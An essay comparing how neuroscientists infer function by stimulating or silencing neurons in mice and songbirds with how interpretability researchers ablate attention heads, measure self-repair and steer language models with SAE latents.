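Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019) tested natural groups in *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*. They trained mice to lick for water when they saw one moving pattern of stripes (Go) and not to lick for another (No-Go). The researchers found the neurons that were active together during the Go pattern, about 14 per mouse, and used a statistical model to pick out members likely to activate the others. Performance is the percentage of Go trials on which the mouse licked minus the percentage of No-Go trials on which it did.

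| Stimulated neurons | Effect on the Go ensemble | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 13 outside the ensemble, with a clear Go pattern | Reliably active on 4% of Go trials instead of 88% | Fell from 82% to 67% |
| Two influential members, with a faint pattern | Reliably active on 92% of Go trials instead of 47% | Rose from 58% to 83% |
| Two influential members, with no pattern | Fully active on about 5% of trials | 71% when fully active, 18% when partly active |

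Stimulating other members of the ensemble did not make it more reliable, so the choice of neurons mattered. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues conclude that ensembles can be both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, but the evidence for necessity is weak. The first experiment added unrelated activity instead of just removing the ensemble, and that activity may have confused the mice. The mice also scored 67% when the ensemble was almost never active, so they could mostly do the task without it, perhaps by using neurons outside the imaged area.

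The experiment with no pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, although its result looks the most dramatic. The researchers compared trials in which the stimulation succeeded with trials in which it failed, and it may have succeeded more often when the mouse was alert and about to lick anyway.

The experiment with the faint pattern is the most convincing, because it compares the same task with and without stimulation. Even there, about two-fifths of the improvement came from the mice licking less on No-Go trials. Stimulating members of the No-Go ensemble did not make that ensemble more reliable, so it's unclear why the mice made fewer of these mistakes.

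Other experiments support the general result. *Cortical layer-specific critical dynamics triggering perception* (2019) reports that stimulating small groups of neurons could make mice respond as if they had seen stripes at a particular angle, and that the resulting activity resembled natural responses. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* checks for such a resemblance by training a decoder only on responses to real stripes, then giving it the activity caused by stimulation alone. The decoder was able to classify this activity.

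The number of neurons stimulated can matter as much as which ones they are. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* (2025) found that stimulating neurons with the same preferred angle had opposite effects on the surrounding network depending on how many the researchers stimulated. An experiment that tests only one group size could therefore mislead researchers about what the group normally does.

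### Silencing and damage give different answers

*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) showed that silencing a brain area can make it look essential for a skill that it doesn't store. The researchers trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Rats can still do this after losing the relevant part of the motor cortex, at least when tested five to ten days later. But when the researchers used a drug to temporarily silence a much smaller part of that area, the rats did very badly. One rat received both treatments. The drug disrupted its skill, but the skill was intact ten days after the permanent damage.

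They found the same thing in zebra finches, whose song depends on a brain area called HVC. Another area, Nif, sends signals to HVC. Birds without Nif sang normally when they resumed singing two days after surgery. When the researchers instead silenced Nif with a drug, the birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their song resembled the babbling of young birds. The same dose given slightly above Nif had no such effect.

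To see what happened in between, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC fell immediately, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. HVC's spontaneous activity then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours, so about 95% of the drop would disappear in ten hours. By the second day the song was normal again. Some birds recovered without having sung since surgery, so practice can't explain their recovery. Otchy and colleagues suggest that HVC's neurons adjust their own sensitivity when they lose input, and a simulation of this process produced a similar recovery.

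An "instructive" brain area contributes information that a behaviour needs, while a "permissive" one only keeps other areas in working order. In songbirds, the area Nif seems to be permissive for adult song. Silencing it disrupts the song because another area, HVC, suddenly loses its usual input, not because the song is stored in Nif.

The type of silencing also matters. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025) describes shining light for 200 milliseconds on the nerve fibres from Nif to HVC in four singing birds. The light had changed HVC's activity in anaesthetized birds, but it didn't measurably change the song. *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, was not surprised that temporary and permanent changes had different effects. He thinks the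 brain works on several timescales, so any one manipulation may reveal only part of how it works.

Damaging a brain area can also hide its contribution. *Methods matter*, a 2018 guide to these techniques, describes two areas that can each trigger eye movements. Animals that permanently lose one area have only temporary problems, while those that lose both have lasting ones. A researcher who damaged one area at a time and tested the animals later might conclude that neither area was important.

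### Self-repair in transformers

Something similar happens when researchers remove attention heads, the separate parts of an attention layer. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how far later components make up for the loss. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, leaving aside anything later layers do with it. Then

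self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the effect on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after they replaced the output of a head that had supported that token.

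Part of this is simple arithmetic. Before predicting a token, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a helpful head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by less and everything else counts for slightly more. If *S* is the old divisor and *S*′ the new one, then

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × old logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

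Suppose the old logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. This drop is less than half the head's direct effect, so the head seems less important, even though no later head or neuron has responded to its absence. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. Some of the rest comes from a few MLP neurons that normally cancel part of what earlier components write, and have less to cancel when a head is removed.

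Researchers have studied self-repair most closely in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. When researchers remove these heads, others partly compensate. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of this compensation to two "negative" heads that normally lower the logit of a name the model is already about to predict.

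*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of what looks like repair is opposition that was present before the ablation. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct logit and a later head always subtracts 0.6 times that amount, so together they add 0.4. Removing the first head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.4 instead of 1. The formula gives a self-repair of 0.6, even though the later head's rule has not changed. In the task with the names, all seven heads that fit the paper's law relating the size of the change to the response were opposing heads of this kind.

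*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for real backups, heads that may do nothing until the main heads (the name movers) are removed. The method measures the damage from removing each head, first in the intact model and then with the name movers already removed, and ranks the heads by the increase. It ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed a different set of components with a similar overall effect, the method did no better than chance at finding the same backups, so these backups seem to be specific to the name movers.

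The two explanations are compatible, and both probably apply to some heads. Doubling the first head's output would be a good way to tell them apart. A head that acts as a counterweight should then subtract twice as much, while an inactive backup head should do nothing.

Hu and colleagues rightly argue from both the finches and the attention heads that the effect of a change depends on how the rest of the system responds. But the errors go in opposite directions. Silencing Nif made it look more important for song than it is, while self-repair makes a head look less important than its direct effect suggests. A transformer also has no recovery period, because its weights don't change during the experiment and later layers respond within the same run.

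Redundancy hides the importance of single neurons in the same way, as with Shilov and colleagues' six neurons for "an".

### Steering with SAE latents

Adding a feature is the opposite of ablation. To steer a model, researchers usually add a multiple of a direction *d* to the residual stream while the model writes:

*h*_new = *h* + α*d*

A larger α makes the concept appear more often, but eventually ruins the text.

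Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAE latents with simpler methods in *AxBench*, a benchmark based on two Gemma 2 models. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning. Methods such as difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it, were best at detecting concepts in text. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

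The prompting result doesn't help much with locating features, because a prompt can work without anyone knowing where the model represents the concept. The detection result is more relevant, because difference-in-means also produces a direction, although only for concepts that someone has labelled.

Part of the problem was the choice of latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, distinguish latents that respond to a pattern in the input from those that have an understandable effect on the output. Few latents do both well. Researchers usually choose latents by the text that activates them, which doesn't reliably predict what they do when amplified. Leaving out latents with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective and made SAEs competitive with methods that use labels.

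This fits the distinction between information and effect, since a latent that is active on legal text can detect it accurately even if amplifying the latent doesn't make the model write about law. Failing to steer is therefore weak evidence that a latent is mislabeled. Successful steering is also limited evidence that the label is right, because α can push a latent far beyond its normal range, and the mouse experiments suggest that a stronger push can have a different kind of effect. The same limitation applies to the steering results for Shafran and colleagues' groups of MLP neurons.

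### Six principles and two cases

Hu and colleagues propose five principles for getting from an observation to a mechanism, plus a preliminary one about measurement. They are easier to judge when applied to real cases, such as the latent for "short" that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B, which had absorbed the feature "starts with S", or the Go ensemble in the 2019 mouse experiments.

| Principle | Latent for "short" | Go ensemble |
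|---|---|---|
| 0. Results depend on measurement | Absorption varies with the SAE's width and sparsity | Images about 200 milliseconds apart hide precise timing |
| 1. The choice of unit is a hypothesis | The "starts with S" direction may be a better unit | Two members can activate the rest, but other members can't |
| 2. Information may be present but unused | Ablation impairs naming the first letter | Stimulation changes licking |
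| 3. An effect does not reveal the role | Removing the "S" part of the direction removes the effect | Could be seeing the pattern or preparing to lick |
| 4. Roles must fit together | How later layers use the latent is unclear | Which neurons read the ensemble is unclear |
| 5. Look for what stays the same | Absorption recurs across SAEs, but latents often differ | Similar effects in six mice |

The latent does better on the third principle, because removing the "starts with S" part tested a specific explanation of its effect. Ablating the whole latent would only have shown that the latent had an effect.

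The ensemble's role is less certain. When mice wrongly licked at the No-Go pattern, 3.5 Go neurons were active, close to the 4.2 active when they correctly licked at a faint Go pattern. Only 0.9 were active when they failed to lick at the Go pattern. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues suggest that the mice licked at the No-Go pattern because the ensemble made them perceive the Go pattern. But the ensemble might also represent an expectation of water or a decision to lick. One could test this by training the same mice to lick at the other pattern instead. The ensemble should keep responding to the original stripes if it represents them, but switch to the other pattern if it represents the decision.

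The fourth principle concerns how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues give the example of a part of the mouse brain that prepares movements. When researchers briefly silenced it in one hemisphere, its activity there soon returned to the planned pattern, but when they silenced it in both, the pattern did not recover before the movement was due. Each side can therefore keep the plan and restore it in the other, which researchers could not have shown by silencing only one side.

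The principles are sensible, and they show that a good result on one question doesn't settle the others. Their main weakness is that they don't specify how much evidence is enough. Almost any study leaves the fourth and fifth principles open, so it is not much of a criticism that a study fails to satisfy all of the principles. The principles are more useful for deciding which experiment to do next.

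### Which obstacles disappear

Many of the difficulties in these brain experiments are practical. Neuroscientists can stimulate only neurons that respond to light, and they cannot repeat a trial with the brain in exactly the same state. Pompili and colleagues add that the imaging needed to aim light at chosen neurons is too slow to detect when their assemblies are active. None of these limits applies to a transformer.

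A researcher can hold every later component at its original output so that none can compensate, then release them one at a time to see which respond. Rushing and Nanda used this approach to separate the effect of rescaling from the rest of self-repair. The equivalent in a finch would be to silence Nif while keeping HVC's activity normal, then let HVC's neurons change one at a time.

Even with complete access, the result of removing a unit can depend on whether it is replaced with zero, its average or its value on other text. For one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, setting the output to zero could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token. No later component could respond to the change, so only the rescaling in the final layer normalization could have caused this.

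Altering a network may also put it in a state that no text would produce. A reasonable check would be to adapt the decoder test from the mouse experiments, by training a classifier on ordinary activations and testing whether it still detects the feature after steering. If steering along a direction changes the output but the classifier doesn't detect the feature, the direction may be acting in a way the model never normally uses.

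Redundancy is probably the hardest of these problems because the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the group. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons, which form about 679 million pairs, and testing every pair would still miss a function that any one of three neurons can perform. Conditional co-ablation avoids most of this search, but it has to start from a set of components already known to be important. Assembly methods could suggest such sets if neurons that can replace one another also tend to be active together. But a recording of the intact network would not show a backup that becomes active only when the others fail.
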